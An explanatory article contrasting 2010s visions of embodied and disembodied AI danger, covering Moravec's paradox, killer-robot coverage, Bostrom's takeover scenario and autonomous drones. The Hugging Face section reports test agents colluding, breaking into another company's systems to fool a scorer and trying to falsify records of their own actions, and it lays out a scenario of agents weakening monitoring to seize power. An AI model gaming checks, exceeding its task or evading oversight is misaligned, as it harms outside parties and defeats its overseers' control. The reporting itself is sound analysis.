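# Robots and software in 2010s predictions of AI danger

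## How people pictured powerful AI in the 2010s

As artificial intelligence (AI) advanced quickly in the 2010s, researchers, campaigners, economists and film-makers described where it might lead. Many imagined a machine with a body, such as a robot that did housework, a driverless car or a weapon that chose its own targets. Others imagined a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain, and it might have no body.

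Software that had learned largely from human text reached the public first, and robots came later and unevenly. Programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions and write prose and code, and their newer versions carry out long tasks on a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the report's release that February, put the weekly users of the leading systems at 700 million.

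Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced an image generator in a 2022 post, *DALL•E 2*. He recalled that the conventional wisdom a decade earlier was that AI would affect physical labour first, then cognitive labour, and perhaps creative work some day. The order now seemed to be reversed. This is one executive's memory in a product announcement, but Altman's earlier remarks partly support it. Fortune (2023) reported that at a 2014 conference Altman, then president of the startup fund Y Combinator, said a computer doctor would "out-crunch the numbers" but computers were nowhere near good at cases needing judgment, creativity or empathy. These remarks support the claim about creative work, but they don't show how many people expected robots to come first.

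### The forms of AI

A capable AI system can take the form of a robot, a vehicle, a weapon, a program that answers, or a program that acts. Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a machine it controls. The clearest example is a general-purpose robot, which OpenAI (2016) hoped to produce by teaching an off-the-shelf machine to do basic housework. Vehicles are another example, and Google was already testing driverless cars on public roads at the start of the decade. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that "self driving car" first meant a family car with nobody at the wheel and no remote driver; people now use the phrase for taxi services. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each one. AI researchers who signed an open letter in July 2015 gave the example of an armed quadcopter that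 hunts for people matching a description.

Disembodied AI runs as software and affects the world only through computers, networks and people. A digital assistant such as Apple's Siri, released in 2011, answers questions and does small tasks on request. An autonomous software agent does more of the work without prompting. In 2016, OpenAI planned an agent that would take a complex task described in ordinary language and ask for clarification where the description was ambiguous. The most extreme form is a superintelligence without a body. The best-known example from the 2010s is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which invents new technologies to turn everything within reach into paper clips.

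An agent is a system, with or without a body, that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Tool AI, by contrast, returns answers or plans and leaves the acting to people.

Many agents of the 2010s learned by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which actions that earn reward become more likely. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already sketched the idea in *The Universal Robot* (1991). He imagined a program that gives a kitchen robot weighted alternatives at each step, such as chopping beef with the right hand or the left. A task done well triggers a "pleasure" routine that raises the weights of the most recent choices, and a collision triggers a "pain" routine that lowers them, so a robot that keeps hitting its elbow on the cabinet gradually switches hands.

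The software that came instead was the large language model, a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, the model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. Repeating this over an enormous body of writing produces a model that can continue almost any text, including a question.

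### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists had long known that skills easy for people, such as grasping and walking, are hard for machines, and that skills hard for people are often easy for machines. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to play checkers or take intelligence tests as well as an adult, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

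According to Moravec, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to computers in the early 1970s. The computers' reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Two decades later, a desk-sized computer could play chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary pieces would have been complex and unreliable.

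Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have competed at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do these things very well and without apparent effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it. Moravec estimated that matching the human retina would take about a billion computations a second, and scaled this up to about ten trillion for the whole brain. By the same estimates, an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, roughly level in narrow fields like chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

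On a simple reading, Moravec's paradox implies that software will advance faster than robots. Moravec (2000) came close to saying so in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, where he wrote that computing might soon automate most of people's informational needs and still leave construction, repair, cleaning and transport to humans. But in 1991 he had counted common sense, along with seeing and walking, among the things that are hard for machines. A medical program of the time might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Someone who held this view had good reason to expect better theorem provers, but much less reason to expect a program that could chat about anything before a robot could clear the table.

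Moravec's paradox is also of doubtful predictive value. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and many others are hard for both, such as picking hit songs or deciphering lost scripts. Researchers find neither group interesting, and if both are left out, the remaining tasks will show a strong inverse relation between difficulty for people and difficulty for computers, whatever the truth about tasks in general. Computer vision was a standard example of a skill beyond machines until object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, makes the weaker claim that difficulty for humans correlates at best weakly with difficulty for AI. This fits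 the history better, since computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at picking out cats in photographs until the 2010s.

### The argument that intelligence needs a body

Some researchers went further and held that a machine would never become intelligent by reasoning alone. Brooks, the best known of them in AI, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* and *Intelligence without Reason* that the field should build on mobile robots. In 1991 he defined two terms central to this idea. A situated robot deals with the here and now of the world, not with abstract descriptions of it. An embodied robot experiences the world directly through its body, so its actions immediately affect what it senses. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers is neither situated nor embodied.

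Philosophers and psychologists developed a parallel view of human minds under the name embodied cognition. Standard cognitive science treats thinking as computation over internal symbols, with the brain as the computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* sorts the opposition to this into three claims:

- An organism's body limits the concepts it can acquire, so that creatures with different bodies would understand the world differently.
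- Science should give up notions such as symbol and inference in favour of ones better suited to a creature that moves about in its surroundings.
- The body is literally part of the cognitive system, and more than a cause acting on it.

Not everyone in the movement accepts all three, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* finds that they share the view that cognition requires embodiment.

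For language, the argument rests on what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem in 1990. A dictionary defines words by other words, but a child learns "cup" by seeing, grasping and spilling cups, and the word gets its meaning from that contact. On this view, a program that has only handled symbols is shuffling marks that mean nothing to it. *Virtual Embodiment* (2016) called embodiment "essential for developing human-level natural language semantics" and proposed to supply the bodies cheaply by putting artificial agents inside video games. Researchers still defend the wider thesis. *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) traces it from Brooks to the psychologist Linda Smith's "embodiment hypothesis" of 2005, by way of Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, who argued in 1999 that intelligence arises from the structure and function of an agent's body.

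Moravec used similar premises to propose a research programme with dates. He argued that robotics would bring the fastest progress on the hardest problems because it followed the same order as evolution. He expected robots as competent as reptiles between 2000 and 2010, and robots that learned like small mammals in the 2010s. In the 2020s, robots perhaps as smart as monkeys would rehearse tasks in an internal simulation. In the 2030s, engineers would combine that simulation with a conventional reasoning program to make a machine with most human abilities.

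In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), Oren Etzioni replied to Brooks that robotics was neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. He argued that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that agents working in them are cheap to build and let researchers avoid many difficult side issues with cameras and motors. His group at the University of Washington built such agents, called "softbots". *UW computer scientists work to make computers smarter*, an article in University of Washington Magazine, describes a softbot named Rodney tracing a person through a bibliographic database to the University of Maryland, then to an email address, and from there to a phone number. Etzioni already worried that softbots could cause harm.

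Large language models have revived the dispute but not settled it. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan (2026) accept part of the old argument. They agree that symbols need a mechanism that ties them to consistent meanings outside themselves, but argue that a body is only one way to provide it and there may be others. Philosophers still disagree about whether a model that learned from text understands what it writes. Many people had concluded from the old argument that machines would need senses and limbs before they could hold a useful conversation, and that turned out to be wrong.

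### What AI could do between 2012 and 2017

That expectation looked sensible at the time because AI was getting better at vision and at learning by practice, which are much of what a robot needs. The great success of the early 2010s was in vision, where deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, suddenly worked once researchers ran it on graphics processors. The next successes were in games. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, used reinforcement learning, a general method for learning by practice, to train a program on dozens of Atari video games from the screen image and the score. In March 2016 its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, four games to one.

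Software was less capable with language. Siri and Amazon's Alexa could take spoken requests, and Business Insider's *Elon Musk's $1 billion nonprofit wants to build a robot* described the chatbots of 2016 as fit for simple jobs like looking up movie times. In June 2016, OpenAI wrote that promising algorithms existed for answering questions, parsing sentences and translating, but none for carrying on a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions. Programming seemed just as distant. In an essay on mistaken predictions, Brooks (2017) wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class.

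Housework was also hard to automate, and people in the field knew it. MIT Technology Review's *The Robot You Want Most Is Far from Reality* (2016) called a cleaning robot a "remarkably daunting" challenge, because it would have to recognise different kinds of mess, plan its way from room to room and cope with surprises. In a survey the same year, machine learning researchers predicted dates for milestones ranging from folding laundry to writing simple Python code. Nobody could tell from the state of the art which would come first. The paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared only in June 2017.

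### Forecasts, scenarios, teaching examples and bets

People made different kinds of statements about this future, and critics often judge them all by the same standard. One kind is the dated forecast, which names an event and a year. On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated forecasts with labels that make a wrong one hard to excuse: NET for "no earlier than" a year, BY for "by" a year, and NIML for "not in my lifetime", which Brooks defined as not before 2050. For example, a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog is labelled NET 2048. Such forecasts can be checked against the date, provided everyone agrees on what would count as such a robot.

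A scenario is a story about how events might unfold. In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, set in 2035, a computer called VIKI uses a new line of humanoid robots to take over the world. A scenario like this is better judged by whether each step could happen, and by how closely events have followed the same path, than by whether it comes true in the year it is set.

Teaching examples isolate a single point and may be absurd on purpose. The paper-clip machine illustrates misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended. Brooks attacked it as a prediction, arguing that any program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the problems it was causing. The objection has some force against anyone who expects such a machine. A defender of the lesson can reply that the machine might understand the harm and have no reason to care. This is a disagreement about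 how goals relate to intelligence.

OpenAI's household robot project was a research bet rather than a forecast. In its 2016 announcement, OpenAI gave no date, warned that details might change, and described general learning algorithms as part of the aim, alongside the robot. Such a project can fail without proving a forecast wrong, and it can also produce useful results that its backers did not plan.

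Moravec's timetable from reptile to human puts dated forecasts inside a scenario, so a reader can grade the dates and judge the story more leniently. A fair verdict on any statement depends on what the person said, when they expected it to happen, which form of AI they meant, and what had happened by December 2026. The form is easy to forget, as a forecast by Brooks shows. Brooks predicted in 2018 that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that its key paper was already in print. Both parts held up, but Brooks named no form of AI and admits having had "no idea it would be LLMs", so the forecast earns full credit for timing and none for form.

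## Killer robots in the headlines and superintelligence without a body

In the mid-2010s, journalists and AI safety researchers often warned that a machine could escape human control, but they pictured different machines. News stories tended to show a metal humanoid, sometimes armed. The researchers who worried most imagined a program running on computers, and some of them found the robot images exasperating.

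### The Terminator in the newspapers

The difference caused a quarrel in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a closed conference of about 70 researchers in San Juan, Puerto Rico. It then published an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI, six months before the letter on autonomous weapons. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused CNET and BBC News of presenting this mild letter as a call to protect humanity from machines. Neither outlet had quoted anyone who worked on the letter. Reporters also kept repeating warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who were not AI researchers.

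Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, told the magazine that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned about systems that reach their goals in ways nobody anticipated. However, the research document that accompanied the letter had a section on superintelligence, and within days Musk committed $10 million to the institute's research grants, saying that civilisation might not recover from some outcomes. The magazine then added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in the question.

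The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, offers some reasons why the pictures showed robots. People model intelligent beings on themselves and imagine machines doing human jobs. Film-makers need bodies on the screen, and the easiest way to put a machine into a human drama is to have an actor play it. News editors short of time and money then pick a stock image that readers will recognise. According to the report, the Terminator was "the image of choice" for many British news outlets when they discussed AI safety.

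The choice is odd even as a reading of the film, because in the *Terminator* story a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and the robots come afterwards. Fiction also had plenty of AI without a body, such as the mainframe computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon is a Harsh Mistress* and the Minds that run society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Fictional robots aren't always frightening, either. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced the report, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat who is typical of the friendlier machines in Japanese fiction.

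The Royal Society based its findings on four workshops with more than 150 experts, not on a count of pictures. Researchers who counted news articles found fewer killer robots than the complaints suggest. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles from American news sources between 2012 and 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. Only 480 used the "Killer Robots" frame, mainly to discuss autonomous weapons. The frame's share of AI articles peaked in 2015 and had fallen to 0.2 percent by 2020. More than 95 percent of the articles used none of the study's four frames.

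That search covered only words, so it would miss a plainly worded article about software that ran with a Terminator photograph. Its terms, which ranged from "slaughterbots" to "existential risk", also mixed weapons with bodiless superintelligence. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs* (2025) examined 818 images from six German print outlets and found that people appeared more prominently than robots. The images date from 2019, 2022 and 2023, so they don't show what British readers saw in 2015.

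Surveys give better evidence that the public associated AI with bodies. Nextgov's *People Are Scared of Artificial Intelligence For All the Wrong Reasons* (2017) describes Royal Society research in which participants worried most about robots physically hurting them. They saw self-driving cars and robots in the home as very risky, but were less afraid of AI in policing and healthcare, where bad decisions can also do serious damage.

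Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain online for *Scary Robots* and weighted the answers to represent the population. Of the 622 who explained AI in their own words, 25 percent mentioned robots, while 42 percent described computers doing something like thinking, learning or deciding. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, and two named *The Terminator*. Films may have shaped what people imagined even if they didn't mention them, but the survey offers little direct support for blaming one film.

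The same survey shows that many people could worry about AI even when no robot was mentioned. Forty-four percent of respondents had already heard the claim that "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", and 45 percent were concerned by it, while 7 percent were excited. Thirty percent thought it likely to come true and 16 percent thought it unlikely. Cave and colleagues called this the "uprising" story, though the claim mentions only computers.

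### "Merely an internet connection"

The Future of Life Institute answered the headlines on a web page, *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. The page cites a poll from the 2015 conference and recommends talks from a 2017 conference, so this version dates from 2017 or later. It is written in the first person and sympathises with Brooks and other roboticists who felt that tabloids had demonised them.

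The page identifies up to three misconceptions in a headline about Hawking and the "rise of robots". The first is that AI becomes dangerous when it becomes conscious. The author replies that a driverless car that hits a pedestrian does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. The second is that the machine must turn evil. People who build a dam over an anthill have nothing against ants, and a very capable machine with the wrong goal could treat people with the same indifference. The third is that the danger comes mainly from robots. Misaligned superhuman AI, the author writes, needs "no robotic body, merely an internet connection". It might outwit financial markets, out-invent human researchers, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. It could also pay people to do physical work for it or trick them into doing it.

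This correction was fair to the researchers it defended, but it did not represent the views of the whole field. Selman also rejected the killer robots, but he still thought superintelligence was a job for "a few people". The page's list names things that a superintelligence could do online without showing how any of them would lead to control of the physical world. Showing this would require a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a system could cause harm and what it would need at each step.

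### How software was supposed to gain physical power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had proposed one such route in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008). An AI that had mastered molecular design would order custom DNA by mail and get an unwitting person to combine what arrived. This would produce crude nanotechnology (machinery at the scale of molecules), which the AI would use to build better machinery until it no longer needed human help.

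Yudkowsky's story tries to show how a machine could get past a physical bottleneck, a step in a plan that software can't do alone because it needs human labor, equipment, materials or laboratory time. The machine uses other people's labor for the first step, then builds its own equipment to do the rest. Mail-order DNA was already a business in 2008, but the nanotechnology was hypothetical, and in 2026 nobody had built anything like it.

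The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general account in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, summarises six "superpowers" that would help an AI to take control of the world:

- **Intelligence amplification:** making itself more intelligent.
- **Strategizing:** reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- **Social manipulation:** winning support, steering people's choices and talking its way out of human control.
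- **Hacking:** stealing computers, money and infrastructure, or escaping through a computer system.
- **Technology research:** creating military force, surveillance or space transport.
- **Economic productivity:** earning the money to pay for a takeover.

None of Bostrom's six superpowers requires a body. He counts an AI's ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of global civilisation combined. An AI would not need all six at the start, because some skills can produce others. A system good enough at AI research, for instance, could give itself social skills.

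The takeover scenario has four phases. In the "pre-criticality" phase, researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the AI takes over most of that work, and its intelligence grows explosively. In the third phase, it prepares covertly by making a long-term plan, behaving well in front of people and escaping their control if it has to. In the last phase, it acts openly, perhaps beginning by killing the people who could oppose it. Physical force matters only in this last phase, and by then the AI is supposed to have invented whatever it needs.

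### Would intelligence bring power?

Bostrom argues that people dominate other animals because of a fairly small addition to the mental abilities of apes, so a machine with a much larger addition might dominate people. The myths page makes the same point about tigers, which people control by being smarter, not stronger.

In a review of the book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that this history is selective. Brains grew far more in size and complexity in the long period before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a supercomputer and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse, but elephants do not control mice.

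Members of the reading group had partial answers to Davis. One noted that early humans spread across the planet as chimpanzees never did, which suggests that something important had changed. Another argued that human intelligence only just crossed the threshold at which people could build up knowledge over generations, and that most human power came from this accumulated culture. On this view, intelligence alone gives little power, but a machine that also acquired human knowledge and skills could have a great deal. That answer is stronger now than in 2014, because today's language models learn from human writing. It still does not show that power keeps rising with intelligence, which is what Davis doubted.

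The science writer Michael Chorost objected in Slate that even a superintelligent mind would need time and resources to invent technologies that could destroy humanity. In *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, a reply for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) agreed: "Of course it would." Conn explained that the worry was about the system getting what it needed without people noticing, but admitted that nobody knew how it would do this. This reply shifts the argument from invention to concealment, and it works only if the people in charge of the computers fail to see what is happening on them.

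The economist Robin Hanson argued that futurists like to imagine small systems that make everything they need, while real factories depend on parts, tools and know-how from suppliers all over the world. If he is right, an AI that had a brilliant design would still have to do business with many people to build it. Defenders of the nanotechnology route can point out that a bacterium copies itself from simple chemicals, so compact manufacturing is possible in principle. But living cells took billions of years to evolve, and their existence is little evidence of how quickly an AI could design a substitute.

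A member of the reading group imagined a trading program that gathered trillions of dollars and gave its owner enormous power. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets before they let that happen. Wealth, unlike a weapon, is useful only while other people honour it. A third member was more worried about an AI that ran a shipping company, because it would know how to get things done in the physical world.

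### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. This argument had gone on for more than a decade without a real case of comparable scale. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at the AI safety group Redwood Research.

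OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of test problems called ExploitGym. In each problem, an agent receives software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, the "flag". Under the instructions, an agent that got the flag any other way would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July onwards. They had no direct access to the internet, and each was meant to work in isolation. To find the limits of their ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters that stop its public products from attempting high-risk hacking.

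The test also had an accidental defect. Perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the target programs were impossible to break into through the intended flaw. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents at work. On 8 July one agent set up what became the main message board, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, warned one another about mistakes and sometimes quarrelled.

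The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this collaboration. It began in earnest on 11 July and eventually involved about 700 agents. Roughly 95 percent of them ran on an internal model that, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. When OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility, it said the models had gone after the test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents hardly needed them. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They believed, however, that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never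 put such a check in place, and the agents could have simply handed in their flags.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the information to help the whole group and were generally inclined to help other agents. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks.

The intruders reached a limited number of internal data sets and several login credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no tampering with the models and data it offers to the public. Its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and by 13 July the company had cut off the agents' access. It announced the incident on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.

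OpenAI also did not know at first that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. It said so publicly on 21 July.

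There are reasons to be cautious about the details. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and used AI agents to read most of the material. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The investigators caught them making mistakes and could not rule out that they had lied. This makes the account of the attacking agents' motives less certain than the basic sequence of events, which Hugging Face and OpenAI also describe.

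The break-in confirms the narrow point that AI can do harm without a robot body. Software committed a serious intrusion over a network against a company that had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access, which the myths page had described as sufficient, but they found a way to get it. They were also far from superintelligent, so the harm came at an earlier stage of AI development than the institute's argument required. Some readers still compared the event to films about killer robots. Under Hugging Face's announcement, one wrote that this was "Literally the plot of terminator 2", and another suggested *Terminator 3*.

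### Bostrom's superpowers in 2026

By Bostrom's standard, an AI has one of the six superpowers only if it can outdo the rest of civilisation combined in that area. In December 2026, no AI met that standard for any of them. Measured by ordinary human standards, the results varied much more across the six.

Hacking is the closest match. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a professionally run company, within days, using hijacked accounts on other services. OpenAI described their abilities as "state-of-the-art". But Hugging Face found them and shut them out, partly with its own AI. Bostrom's definition is relative, so an AI that hacks better than any person still lacks the superpower if the defenders have similar tools.

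The agents' strategy was organised but badly mistaken. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the group reached technical milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached. However, the group spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, and it never found a general way around the scorer during the period Wijk and colleagues studied.

The incident is weak evidence on social manipulation because the agents did not have to persuade any person to do anything. They did pressure one another to make sacrifices for the group. In a shorter summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A typical example of the worst cases was a misleading description attached to malicious code.

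Economic productivity and technology research fit the scenario less well. AI earns a great deal of money in 2026, but the money goes to companies. The agents at Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers and took other resources without paying. They invented new ways to cheat but built nothing outside a computer. AI helps with scientific research, but people still control the laboratories and factories that turn a discovery into a physical object.

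Intelligence amplification is under way in a limited sense, since AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI. The agents in July gained ability by pooling their efforts rather than by redesigning themselves, so this was not the rapid self-improvement that Bostrom described.

The July events match parts of the takeover scenario, but out of order, because something like covert preparation happened without an intelligence explosion before it. The agents escaped their isolation and studied ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small, successful tests of this. They targeted the automatic scorer to get a passing grade. Nothing suggests that they planned to take control of OpenAI or the world. They made no attempt at nanotechnology, so the incident doesn't make Yudkowsky's route any less speculative than it was in 2008.

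The incident bears on Conn's reply to Chorost. OpenAI owned the computers and had the records, but its monitoring failed to alert the staff running the test. Hundreds of agents worked together for days and made little effort to hide from people. An AI seeking time and resources might therefore get some of both, at least for a week, without being exceptionally good at concealment.

In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) drew a more alarming conclusion. Compared with the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier, Cotra felt that the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This was a judgement about how far behaviour had moved, not a probability. Cotra expected that within six months leading agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. That forecast falls due in early 2027.

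A reader asked what the physical mechanism would be, listed options including superhuman nanotechnology, a robot coup, biological agents and nuclear weapons, and doubted that most of them would be available so soon. In Cotra's scenario, the hidden agents would first recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, while staff handed over more and more of the work. Governments and armed forces might by then depend on the same systems, and the agents could use that dependence to seize "hard power". An AI would not need to invent its own factories, because people would have built the machines and connected them to the software. But the scenario depends on institutions giving up control over a longer period and failing to notice or act when something goes wrong, whereas Hugging Face noticed within days in July.

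## Autonomous weapons

Of the warnings about AI in the 2010s, the one about autonomous weapons was the most plainly about physical machines. Campaigners called these weapons "killer robots", but most of them had small aircraft in mind rather than the humanoids of *The Terminator*. They wanted governments to ban the weapons to keep the forecast from coming true.

### What the campaigners expected

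Human Rights Watch and other non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. They argued that a machine should never decide whether to kill someone, and that courts would struggle to hold anyone responsible if it killed the wrong person.

Two years later, AI researchers made a more technical forecast in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). They predicted that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", and that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead. They argued that the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they needed no rare materials and armies could mass-produce them cheaply. They expected terrorists, dictators and warlords to get them eventually.

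The campaign now called Stop Killer Robots (2015) published a copy of the letter with the institute's count of 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. Those researchers knew a great deal about what was feasible, but arms races and black markets were outside their field. The ban they wanted was narrower than the slogan suggests. The Conversation's *Open letter* (2015), which presented the text, explained that armed forces could still use any defensive technology they liked. Warships, for example, already carried guns that shot down incoming missiles automatically.

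Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute dramatized the warning in the film *Slaughterbots*, which they showed at UN talks in Geneva in November 2017. In the film, a salesman on a stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone with a camera, face recognition and a few grams of explosive. The drone flies at a dummy's forehead and detonates. Swarms of these drones later kill politicians and students, and nobody can tell who sent them.

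The parts of the forecast have fared very differently:

| Prediction or demand | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Feasible within years | Correct |
| Cheap | Correct for attack drones in general |
| Mass-produced | Correct for attack drones, not shown for drones that choose their own targets |
| Target selection without a person | Correct in a few reported cases |
| Use by states | Very wide for piloted drones, rare for independent ones |
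| Use by terrorists | Correct for piloted drones only |
| A treaty | Not achieved |

### Who chooses the target

Most of these results depend on how much the machine decides. A pilot flies an ordinary attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera. The 2015 letter excluded these drones because a person makes every targeting decision.

Terminal guidance automates the last stretch of a drone's flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software tracks the marked shape from one video frame to the next and steers towards it. The drone can then hit the target even if jamming cuts the radio link. A weapon selects its own target only if its software searches an area, picks what to attack and attacks it without anyone's approval.

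By far the largest body of evidence comes from Ukraine. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) attributes the percentage in its title to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister. It is one politician's figure for battlefield strikes and covers drones of every kind.

Many of those drones have become harder to jam without becoming more autonomous. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin cable behind it that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to block. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), such drones make up 70 percent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

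A cable limits a drone's range and can snag, so both sides still have reasons to want better software. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("Development can no longer be stopped", 2026) describes growing use of AI-guided drones and warns that jamming may stop working. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), on drones that work without GPS or a constant link, reports that AI helps them navigate, recognise targets and correct their course, but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

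These kinds of drone are harder to tell apart at the front than in theory. In Мартищенко's Radio Svoboda report *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found, struck. Already without an operator"), a speaker says that the AI can spot a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see, and then guides the drone towards it. A person may still launch that drone and approve the attack, but the software has played a large part in choosing the target.

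There is much less evidence of fully independent attacks. In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and that their makers had programmed such weapons to attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone acting on its own had killed anyone. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' view that drones able to strike independently have been used in select instances but not widely. Activists who want an urgent ban have little reason to play down the use of these weapons, so their view that it is not widespread deserves some weight.

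The signatories were therefore right about feasibility, though one narrow kind of autonomous weapon was already old in 2015. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives at the source. Recognising a particular kind of person from the air, as the quadcopter in the letter was supposed to do, is much harder than finding a radar, which transmits a signal.

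### Price, numbers and spread

The letter's reasoning about raw materials has held up well. A small attack drone costs a few hundred dollars because its motors, batteries and cameras come from the consumer electronics industry, while a guided anti-tank missile can cost more than a hundred thousand.

Cheap drones also create a financial reason to add autonomy. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. If a $500 drone hits its target on 15 percent of flights, each hit costs about $3,300. If extra hardware and software add $200 and raise the rate to 75 percent, each hit costs about $930. These prices are illustrative, but they show why an army might buy autonomous navigation even if it had no interest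 in removing the pilot.

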